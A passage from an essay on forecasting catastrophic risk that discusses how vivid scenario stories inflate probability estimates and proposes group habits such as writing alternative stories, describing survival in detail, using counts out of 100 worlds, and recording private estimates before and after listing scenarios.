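The size of the effect is even harder to transfer. Adding Poland more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, but that was an increase of only a third of a percentage point. Explaining an Expos win added 23 points, but raised the estimate by only half. Someone who starts with a 10% estimate of the risk of catastrophe can't tell from these results whether a vivid story will raise it to 11% or 30%. The direction of the bias is better established than its size, so changing how the group works makes more sense than subtracting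 a correction from its answers.

### Working habits

After finishing one story, a writer should write an alternative before estimating anything. The alternative doesn't have to be the opposite of the first story, but the writer should believe it could happen. If the group wants many alternatives, it should divide them among its members and tell them that getting stuck reflects the limits of their knowledge more than the limits of what could happen.

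The group should also describe survival in about as much detail as catastrophe. Otherwise it will be comparing five detailed disasters with a vague idea of survival. When it asks for estimates, it can ask for counts, such as "of 100 worlds like ours, how many end in catastrophe by 2050?" Each person should answer that before saying how many of the 100 follow a particular story. The counts for separate stories then have to add up to less than the total, leaving some worlds for routes to catastrophe that nobody has written down.

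Everyone should privately estimate the total risk before the group lists any stories, and again when the set is finished. Anyone whose estimate has risen should try to name a route to failure they hadn't considered before, or a fact that made a familiar route more likely. If they can't, the list itself probably raised their estimate, and they should move back towards their first one.
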